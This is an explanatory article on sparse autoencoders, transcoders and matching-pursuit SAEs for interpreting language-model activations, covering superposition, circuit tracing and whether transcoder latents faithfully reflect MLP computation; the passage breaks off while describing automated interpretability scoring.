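# Transcoders and matching pursuit as alternatives to sparse autoencoders, and how well their features separate concepts

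## What sparse autoencoders do and what they assume

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can interpret. At each layer, a language model holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean much. An SAE rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as French text or a mention of a dog.

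Two newer designs have the same goal but use different methods. A transcoder predicts the output of a model component from its input, and a matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) selects its directions one at a time. Both are easiest to understand by how they differ from the standard SAE and its assumptions.

### Activations and neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. Researchers can therefore collect activations at several sites. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan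 and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In every layer of the two smaller models, they covered the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP.

The MLP's neurons are the outputs of its nonlinear function. The function acts on each number separately, so there is some reason for a concept to line up with a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because the model would compute exactly the same thing if you multiplied the stream by any invertible matrix and undid the change in the weights that follow.

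Even in the MLP, individual neurons mostly don't line up with single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, as opposed to monosemantic, which means responding to a single concept.

### Superposition

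The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks represented only the two most important, giving each its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, they represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, they represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

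Overlap has a cost. Write an activation as $x = \sum_j f_j w_j$, where $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $w_j$ its direction. Taking the dot product of $x$ with some readout vector $v_i$ gives

$$v_i \cdot x = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

The second term is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features. Superposition causes little error only if features are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has dot product $-1/2$. Each feature is read along its own direction. If only one feature is active, with strength $t$, the three readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting negative numbers to zero recovers the true strengths exactly. If all three are active with equal strength,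 the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from the one where no feature is active.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they may seem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the axes set by the architecture need not match the directions learned in training. For example, if two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in networks they had forced to be so sparse that superposition was impossible. They explain this with a toy case in which one on-off neuron represents four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for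 two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. On either account, the concepts may still be represented as directions, and the task is to find them.

### The standard SAE

An SAE learns those directions without labels. For an activation $x$ of length $m$ it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b\big), \qquad \hat{x} = D z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

The encoder, on the left, subtracts a fixed offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, multiplies by a matrix $W$ with $p$ rows, adds a bias to each of the $p$ results, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ that sets most of them to zero. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation from whatever survived. Training minimises

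$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, R(z),$$

that is, the reconstruction error plus a penalty $R$ on codes with too much in them. In some variants a hard limit replaces the penalty.

Each of the $p$ units is called a latent. Its row of $W$ determines when it fires, and its column of $D$, scaled to length one, is the direction it contributes. These columns are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because it is uncertain whether a learned unit matches a feature of the model.

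The dictionary width $p$ is normally much larger than $m$, to leave room for features in superposition. For an MLP with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Researchers choose the width, so it is not an estimate of how many features the model has, and a wide dictionary can contain many near-duplicates.

Sparsity has its own measure, L0, the average number of latents active per token. Reconstruction almost always improves as L0 rises, so a comparison between two SAEs means little unless their L0 is about the same. The main variants differ in how they keep it low:

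- ReLU SAEs set negative scores to zero and add a penalty on the sum of the latents' values (an L1 penalty). The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active.
- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ highest scores for each token and zero the rest.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so the average is fixed but one token may use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, pass scores above it unchanged, and penalise the number of active latents directly.
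- Matryoshka SAEs select as BatchTopK does, but also train nested parts of the dictionary, starting with the first few latents, to reconstruct the activation on their own.

The Matryoshka design is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific latent has taken over its direction. A latent for "words starting with S" might fail to fire on a word that has its own latent. Shi and colleagues report that on a first-letter test with Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka's nested training cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

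Absorption follows from the training objective, which does not refer to concepts. Using one latent for a combination of two properties incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using a separate latent for each, so the penalty can favor merging things a person would keep apart. Better reconstruction does not necessarily make latents more interpretable either. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, often matched the baseline's fidelity with about half the L0 (the average number of active latents), but blinded human raters found their latents about as interpretable as the baseline's. Researchers therefore measure monosemanticity separately, for example with a concept separability score, which compares a unit's activations across labelled concepts.

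An SAE has tied weights if its encoder is the transpose of its decoder ($W = D^\top$), so that a latent's score is the dot product of the activation with that latent's own atom. Most current SAEs are not tied. The Gemma Scope encoders start as the transpose of their decoders but diverge from it during training. MP-SAEs keep their weights tied, which halves their parameter count.

### Two choices that the alternatives change

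A standard SAE reconstructs its own input, so its dictionary describes what is present at one site in the model but does not directly describe what the next component does with it. Tracing a latent's effect through an MLP means going through the MLP's nonlinear function, so the effect varies with the input. Transcoders instead predict the MLP's output from its input. Skip transcoders add a linear path alongside the latents.

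The other choice is to score all latents in one parallel step. The encoder computes every score from the same activation, without adjusting any score for the part of the activation that other latents already reconstruct. TopK compares the scores to select which latents to keep, but it does not recompute them.

Finding the best sparse code for a given dictionary is a hard problem, and the classical methods are iterative. Bricken and colleagues tried several of them but chose the simpler one-step encoder, because it scales to billions of activations and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself has no way to use. A one-step encoder, by contrast, is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

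If that worry is right, it counts against MP-SAE, because any feature its iterative encoder finds and a simple encoder misses would be suspect. But it remains a conjecture. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Gated SAEs repeated the argument and left the empirical test open. The argument is also less persuasive for a deep model than for the one-layer transformer Bricken and colleagues studied, because a deep model has many later layers that can take an activation apart in stages.

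### Why one parallel step needs nearly orthogonal atoms

Suppose an SAE has found exactly the right atoms $d_j$, so that $x = \sum_j z_j d_j$, and suppose its weights are tied and its biases zero. The score of latent $i$ is then

$$d_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j),$$

the right answer plus interference. If the atoms are perpendicular the interference vanishes and one step is enough.

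Suppose atoms $a$ and $b$ overlap strongly, with dot product 0.8, and a third atom $c$ is perpendicular to both. The activation is $x = a + 0.5c$, so $b$ is absent. The scores are 1 for $a$, 0.8 for $b$ and 0.5 for $c$. A TopK encoder with $k = 2$ selects $a$ and $b$, so it wrongly reports $b$ and misses $c$. A threshold of 0.8 on $b$ would prevent the false positive, but the latent would then also miss $b$ whenever it was present at strength 0.5. Subtracting $a$'s contribution before scoring the other atoms would fix both errors, since $b$'s score would drop to zero and $c$'s would stay at 0.5, but a one-step encoder cannot do this.

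Untying the weights partly helps. The encoder row for $b$ could be $(b - 0.8a)/0.36$, which gives 0 on $a$ and 1 on $b$. But this vector is 1.67 times as long as an atom, so it can amplify whatever else is in the activation. More importantly, a row has only $m$ adjustable numbers, so it cannot cancel all $p - 1$ other atoms when $p$ is much larger than $m$, as it is here.

The mutual coherence of a dictionary, $\mu$, is the largest overlap between any two of its atoms. With $k$ latents active at equal strength, an absent latent can score up to $k\mu$ times that strength, and a present one can score as low as $1 - (k-1)\mu$ times it. A single threshold is certain to separate them only if $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$. For $p$ latents on $m$ neurons, $\mu$ cannot fall below the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues give as $\sqrt{(p-m)/(m(p-1))}$. For an SAE with 4,096 latents on 512 neurons, this bound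 is about 0.041, so even the best possible dictionary guarantees separation only up to 12 active latents. This is a worst case, and in practice interference from different atoms partly cancels, but a one-step encoder still works better the closer the atoms are to perpendicular.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this pressure in trained dictionaries. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 1,000 atoms each, along with an MP-SAE, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The atoms overlapped less in all four one-step SAEs than in the MP-SAE, and least in TopK. This matches what the algebra predicts, although digit images are very different from language model activations. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) states the assumption explicitly in its definition of the hypothesis behind SAEs: there are many more concepts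 than dimensions, few concepts are active at once, and no two directions overlap by more than a small $\varepsilon$. Similar concepts may well break the last condition.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design implies a geometry of concepts, of which near-orthogonality is one example, and that its latents can be monosemantic only if the model's concepts have that geometry. The implied geometry depends on the region of activation space in which a latent fires. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a concept has to be separable from all others by such a boundary. For TopK, the region is a set of cones, so concepts have to differ in angle. Because $k$ is the same for every input, they should also all need the same number of dimensions.

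Their tests on artificial data support this. They placed six clusters of points around a circle in the plane, alternately near the centre and far from it, with each cluster representing a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1, the maximum), but never scored above 0.5 on an inner one, which no straight line separates from the rest. In a second test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only once $k$ exceeded its dimension. These results call for caution because Hindupur and colleagues built the datasets around two properties that their own SAE design was meant to handle, and considered only concepts that exclude one another. Still, the results suggest that a different selection rule should find different concepts. Whether those concepts are cleaner depends on how the model arranges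 its concepts, which is not fully known.

A transcoder still has the interference problem because it normally selects its features in parallel, as an SAE does. Its encoder rows lie in the MLP's input space and its atoms in the output space, so selection is affected by overlap among directions on the input side. MP-SAE has the same reconstruction target as an SAE but selects features one at a time.

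| | SAE | Transcoder | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Activation at one site | Input of an MLP | Activation at one site |
| Target | The same activation | Output of that MLP | The same activation |
| Selection rule | All latents in one parallel step | All latents in one parallel step | One latent at a time, scored on what is still unexplained |
| Aims to recover | Nearly orthogonal concept directions in the activation | A sparse account of what the MLP computes | Concepts in a hierarchy, orthogonal between levels but free to overlap within one |

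## How transcoders work

A transcoder replaces one MLP with an approximation that predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a wide layer of latents of which only a few fire on any one token. Other researchers had already suggested the idea. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and showed how to trace a model's computation through the transcoders.

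### From input to predicted output

For an MLP input $x$, the transcoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

As in an SAE, each latent $i$ has an encoder row $w_i$, which determines when it fires, and an output direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

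If you replace $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ with $x$, this becomes the loss of a ReLU SAE. The rest of the design can stay the same, so later transcoders use the TopK and JumpReLU activation functions from SAEs.

The new target changes what a latent means. In an SAE, the encoder row $w_i$ and the atom $d_i$ are in the same space, and the atom restores the direction that the row detects. In a transcoder, $w_i$ is in the MLP's input space and $d_i$ is in its output space, and the two need not resemble each other. Each latent is a rule that pairs an input condition with an output direction. The goal is to recover the MLP's computation as a list of these rules, only a few of which apply to any one token.

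Dunefsky and colleagues found rules of this kind in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model tends to complete the year with a number above 37, and earlier work had shown that the MLP in layer 10 matters for this. Several of the transcoder's latents in that layer fired on years in a certain range and raised the probability of the years that follow. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance on the task, and it took many more of the MLP's neurons to do as well. One latent boosted all years about equally, and performance dropped sharply whenever the researchers included it.

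To measure fidelity, researchers replace the MLP with the transcoder and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Dunefsky and colleagues found that, at similar L0, transcoders did as well as or better than SAEs trained on MLP outputs in all three models they tried. This is a little surprising, since an SAE receives as input the vector it has to rebuild, while a transcoder has to compute it. But Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, so part of the gap may come from tuning.

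### Two causes with one effect

A small example shows what a transcoder can separate and an SAE on the same MLP's output cannot. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of two unrelated concepts in the MLP's input, say French text and chess, and suppose neither is ever negative. The MLP computes

$$f(x) = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)\big)\, v ,$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction of length one. With French at strength 3 and no chess, the output is $2v$. With chess at strength 3 and no French, it is also $2v$. An SAE trained on the output therefore receives the same vector in both cases. All its training data lie along one line, so it learns one latent, with atom $v$, that fires for French and for chess. A better encoder would not help, because the output no longer contains the difference.

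A transcoder takes $x$ as input, before the MLP merges the two concepts. It can learn one latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ and another that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$, both with output direction $v$. Together they reproduce $f$ exactly, and each latent responds to one concept.

However, the transcoder does not have to do this. A single latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ also reproduces $f$ exactly if French and chess never occur together. It incurs the same sparsity penalty, so the loss is the same for one polysemantic latent as for two monosemantic ones. The merged latent is wrong only when both concepts are present. At $x_1 = x_2 = 2$ it writes $3v$ where the MLP writes $2v$, and at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.8$ it writes $0.6v$ where the MLP writes nothing. Only tokens that contain both concepts therefore push the transcoder to separate them, and such tokens may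 be rare when the concepts are unrelated.

The example favours transcoders only over SAEs trained on MLP outputs. An SAE trained on the MLP's input could also learn separate latents for $x_1$ and $x_2$, as could one trained on the residual stream after the MLP, where both concepts are still present.

In other cases the output SAE comes out ahead. Let $a$ be 1 if a sentence has a plural subject and 0 otherwise, let $b$ be the same for a plural verb, and suppose the MLP writes $v$ when exactly one of them is 1. This function is an exclusive-or, and here it detects agreement errors. A transcoder can build it from two latents, since

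$$\mathrm{xor}(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a) .$$

A transcoder cannot compute the exclusive or of two binary features $a$ and $b$ with a single latent. The latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha a + \beta b + c)$ must equal 1 when only one feature is present, so $\alpha = \beta = 1 - c$. It must equal 0 when both are absent, so $c \le 0$. When both are present, it then equals $2 - c$, which is at least 2 instead of the required 0.

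The MLP's output is either $v$ or nothing, so the SAE on the output needs only one latent, which means "agreement error". The transcoder's latents mean "plural subject with singular verb" and "singular subject with plural verb". Each condition is clear, but it covers only some of the text that a person would label as an agreement error. Transcoder latents represent the conditions under which an MLP acts, while output-SAE latents represent its effects. Both examples are constructed, and how often real MLPs resemble either is an empirical question.

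### Reading connections from the weights

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders mainly for circuit analysis, or finding which parts of a model produce a given behaviour and how they affect one another. SAEs make this awkward because a latent's effect through an MLP varies with the input. If you remove a latent for Polish surnames before an MLP and a latent after it stops activating, this shows a connection only for that input.

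With transcoders, most of the calculation can be done once for all inputs. Take a latent in a later layer with encoder row $w'$. While it is active, its value is $w' \cdot x'$ plus a bias, where $x'$ is the residual stream at that layer. Because the stream is a running sum, $w' \cdot x'$ splits into one term for each earlier component. The term for an earlier MLP is $w' \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. Replacing that MLP with its transcoder gives

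$$w' \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) \;\approx\; \sum_j z_j\, (d_j \cdot w') + \text{constant} .$$

Earlier latent $j$ therefore contributes $z_j$ times $d_j \cdot w'$. The activation $z_j$ depends on the input, but the dot product depends only on the weights of the two transcoders, so it describes a connection that holds for every input. The MLP's nonlinearity is still present, inside the latents, each of which is either on or off.

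Information also reaches a latent from other tokens, through attention. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token and copies information from that token through a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, in proportion to the score. The contribution of token $s$ to the later latent is

$$\text{score}(s) \times \big(W_{OV}^\top w'\big) \cdot x_s .$$

If you fix the scores at their values on a given prompt, this is linear too, and the analysis can continue backwards from $x_s$. But the scores also depend on the residual stream, so the method describes what a head copied but not why it attended there. Dunefsky and colleagues also approximate the normalisation step before each MLP as multiplication by a constant.

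The dot product of a latent's encoder row with each vocabulary token's embedding shows which tokens directly activate the latent. For one latent in GPT-2 small's first layer, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably detects Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

To test this approach, the researchers tried to work out what nine latents did without reading any text that activated them. For one layer-8 latent, they traced strong contributions from semicolon latents on the current token, a latent for years such as 1973 one token back, a surname latent before that, and an opening bracket six tokens back. They guessed that the latent fired on semicolons in bracketed citations, then checked the text that activated it and found they were right. They describe these case studies as qualitative and call for more systematic work.

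### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path from input to output that bypasses the latents:

$$f(x) = W_2\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_2 .$$

Training starts with $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_2$ at the average MLP output, so the transcoder initially outputs that average for every token.

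The extra path is there because sparse latents are bad at representing linear maps. While a given set of $k$ latents is active, a plain transcoder's output is a linear function of $x$ with rank at most $k$, so it responds to at most $k$ independent directions of the input. A real MLP responds to far more. Suppose an MLP's computation includes multiplying its input by a fixed matrix. To copy one direction $u$ of that matrix, a plain ReLU transcoder needs one latent for positive values of $u \cdot x$ and another for negative values, and one of the two is active for nearly every token. A matrix of rank 30 would therefore use about 30 active latents per token, which is most of those available if $k$ is 32. The skip path can compute the same map without using any latents. Paulo and colleagues believe that this frees the latents to represent the more interesting, nonlinear part of the MLP, though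 they did not test this explanation directly.

The path can also change which concepts the latents stand for. With it, the exclusive-or needs only one latent, because for $a$ and $b$ equal to 0 or 1,

$$\mathrm{xor}(a, b) = a + b - 2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1) .$$

The linear path supplies $a + b$, and the latent fires only when both $a$ and $b$ are present, cancelling the output. The latent now represents "plural subject with plural verb", which is not an error.

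The skip path improves fidelity considerably. Paulo and colleagues measured how much the loss of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, rose when they swapped in each network. With 32 active latents, it rose by 1.10 percent with an SAE, 1.23 percent with a plain transcoder and 0.73 percent with a skip transcoder. With 64 active latents, the figures were 0.79, 1.46 and 0.59 percent. The plain transcoder did worse than the SAE both times, unlike in the earlier comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues, so the claim that transcoders are at least as faithful as SAEs is better supported for the skip version. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE raised the loss by 1.60 percent and the skip transcoder by 0.53 percent.

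The drawback of the skip connection is its dense matrix, which no one has interpreted. Paulo and colleagues leave that for future work. Circuit analysis still works because a linear path is easy to trace, but any concept the matrix handles has no latent of its own.

The linear path also lets transcoders predict the residual stream, which otherwise only SAEs do. The model adds the MLP's output to the stream, so adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a prediction of $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ into a prediction of $x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$, the stream after the MLP. (In models that normalise the MLP's input, the identity has to act on the unnormalised stream.) Paulo and colleagues call the result a residual stream transcoder. Its latents are unchanged, so they still describe only what one MLP adds. Everything already in the stream passes through the linear path without being broken into concepts,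 so a residual stream transcoder can't replace a residual-stream SAE for listing what the stream contains.

### Cross-layer transcoders and circuit tracing

When every MLP has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears in layer after layer. For example, in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" in which every latent stood for Copenhagen.

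Their solution was the cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ for the predicted MLP output there,

$$z^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'} .$$

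All layers train together, on the sum of their squared errors plus a sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, z_i^\ell\big) ,$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all of a latent's output vectors joined end to end. Because tanh levels off, a latent that is already strongly active can grow stronger at little extra cost, which brings the penalty closer to a simple count of active latents. On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer version collapsed the seven steps into latents at layer 1.

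Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using up to 30 million latents for Haiku. They then replaced all of a model's MLPs with the latents at once. The modified 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. To leave out easy cases, the set included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

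Reproducing only half of the original model's outputs is not enough to explain a particular answer, so circuit tracing adds a correction. For one prompt, the researchers record the transcoder's error at every layer and token and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention scores and normalisation factors. The corrected model then reproduces the original's outputs exactly on that prompt, and every latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error terms. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph and prune it. By default, pruning removes about 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20 percent.

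In one of their examples, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote the letters D, A and G, which feed a latent that promotes "DAG". "National" plays almost no role in the graph. The researchers suspect that this word acts mainly through attention scores, which the graph leaves out.

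Researchers can now do this on open models without training anything. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library, *circuit-tracer*, which accepts per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used it with open transcoders for Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model answers "an", and its graph contains latents for "accountant" that feed into latents for the article. On "an" examples, turning such latents off made correct answers less likely, and amplifying them in models that had failed made correct answers more likely. On "a" examples, the more common case, neither change had much effect.

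The largest open collection of transcoders is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has transcoders for every layer of all five models, with and without a skip path, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. The skip path reduced reconstruction error at a given L0 for both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. In an attribution graph for one prompt, it also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the output. The cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than the per-layer ones.

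### Partial coverage and compounding errors

A transcoder covers a single MLP, while a residual-stream SAE covers all the information in the residual stream at its layer, including what attention added. Covering a whole model therefore takes a transcoder for every MLP. Paulo and colleagues argue that this may still be a better use of computing power, because earlier work found that SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn nearly the same latents, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones.

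Even a full set of transcoders doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, and sometimes that is what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for its answer traces "B" back to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

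Errors also build up when several transcoders replace their MLPs. Each transcoder is trained on clean inputs from the original model, but the later ones now receive inputs that the earlier ones have distorted. The error terms compensate for this distortion on the original prompt, but it returns when anything changes. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed latents, the corrected model's response one layer later had roughly the same direction as the original model's (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the two responses diverged considerably more over the following layers.

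Image models may tolerate errors better. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell at once, with no error terms. On 512 prompts, the resulting images differed from the originals but showed qualitatively the same content. This is weak evidence about language models, because a picture can contain many small errors and still show the same subject, while a language model has to commit to one token at a time.

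### Does a transcoder compute the output the way the model does?

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately while using a different computation from the MLP's. This objection doesn't apply to an SAE in the same form, because an SAE only describes an activation. A transcoder latent implies that a particular condition in the input causes a particular output. If that is false, the latent may still fit the training data but fail on unusual inputs, which are often the important ones.

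Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case where this happens. The model takes the absolute value of each input number separately, which needs two ReLU neurons per number. Trained on random sparse inputs, a transcoder recovers exactly those neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear over and over, in 5 percent of the data in one experiment. The transcoder now learned an extra latent of the form

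$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b) ,$$

which fires on $p$ and outputs $p$. The model has no special treatment of $p$, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not. It did so because of the sparsity penalty, since the honest solution uses three latents on this input and the memorised one uses a single latent.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the latent gives the right answer on $p$ itself. If the first number drops to 0.9, the true output is $(0.9, 1, 1)$, but the latent gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$, as if each number depended on the other two. Anyone who read the circuit from this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the model combines the three numbers.

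Olah partly defends transcoders. Each one has to match the model's actual state after a single nonlinear step, so it is unlikely to use a completely different algorithm. Similarly, if two sorting programs had to have the same memory contents after every operation, they would probably be the same program. The toy model shows that a transcoder can still use a different algorithm from the model's.

He also suggests a remedy. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix that describes how each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, the true Jacobian has no links between the three numbers and the memorised one links all of them, even though the outputs agree. Training can therefore penalise the difference,

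$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 ,$$

which is cheap to estimate by comparing the two matrices on random vectors. In the toy model this removed the memorised latent, although some of the remaining latents were still slightly off. Olah notes that a transcoder could learn to fake the right Jacobian with latents that have large weights and barely fire. An exact match may not even be desirable, because superposition adds small terms to the true Jacobian that no one would want to model. He describes the whole note as preliminary.

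The Jacobian can also be used to test existing transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how closely the Jacobians of Gemma Scope transcoders match those of the MLPs they imitate. It compares them with the MLP itself when only its top neurons are kept, at the same L0, and with the best match that any matrix of that rank could achieve. One conclusion, given in the subtitle, is that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". A latent that copies a neuron is faithful to the model, but it also mixes whatever concepts the neuron does.

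*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a language model whose mechanism is known, because its MLP output is built as a sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder's output directions matched these vectors more closely than the atoms of an SAE trained on the output, with an average cosine similarity 52.6 percent higher. The transcoder's final prediction error was also 3.8 times lower. So a transcoder can find the real mechanism when that mechanism is sparse, but this MLP was built in the form that transcoders assume, and ordinary MLPs may not have that form.

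The objection is more serious for cross-layer transcoders, because Olah's defence mostly fails. A latent at layer 1 can write directly to layer 10, so it can predict in one step what the model computes in several. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If a latent has an output vector of length 1 for one layer, adding another of the same length for a later layer raises the combined length only to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), and tanh shrinks the increase further. Modelling the intermediate step with a new latent would add a new term to the penalty.

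*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the effect in a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps. The cross-layer transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced the chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different explanations of the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder version in their Copenhagen example. Their per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other across layers, a loop that does not appear in the cross-layer graph. If the model does contain this loop, the cross-layer graph is the wrong one, although it is shorter and easier to read.

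## Whether transcoder features are more interpretable

A latent can match an MLP's computation closely and still be hard for a person to describe, so researchers test interpretability separately. A person or a language model reads the text on which a latent fires and looks for a single pattern. On these tests, transcoders have usually matched or beaten SAEs. The size of the lead depends on which SAE they are compared with, and it could also depend on whether the average gives extra weight to latents that fire often.

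### A blind rating in 2024

In a small first comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled together 50 random latents from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE at the same layer. For each latent, they read the passages that activated it most strongly and recorded whether they saw a pattern. They checked which latents came from the transcoder only after rating all 100. They judged 41 transcoder latents interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 uninterpretable. For the SAE, the counts were 38, 8 and 4.

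With samples this small, chance often produces a gap of three latents, so this is a tie. The kinds of pattern differed more clearly, with 16 of the interpretable SAE latents seeming to fire on a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's.

The SAE in this test reconstructed the MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues chose it because its encoder takes the same input as a transcoder's, and the encoder alone determines when a latent fires. The comparison therefore changes only the training target. An SAE on the MLP's output would also have a different encoder input, which would make any difference in interpretability harder to explain.

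The rating also used only the strongest activations. A latent can look clean there and fire on unrelated text at lower strengths.

### Scores from a language model

Rating latents by hand is slow, so most later studies use an automated interpretability score. Paulo and colleagues recorded where each latent fired over 10 million tokens. They then showed a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short passages in which the latent fired, four from each tenth of its activation range, with the active tokens highlighted. The model wrote a description of the latent. The same model then had to apply the description to a new set of passages, in three different tests:

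- In detection, it decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage.
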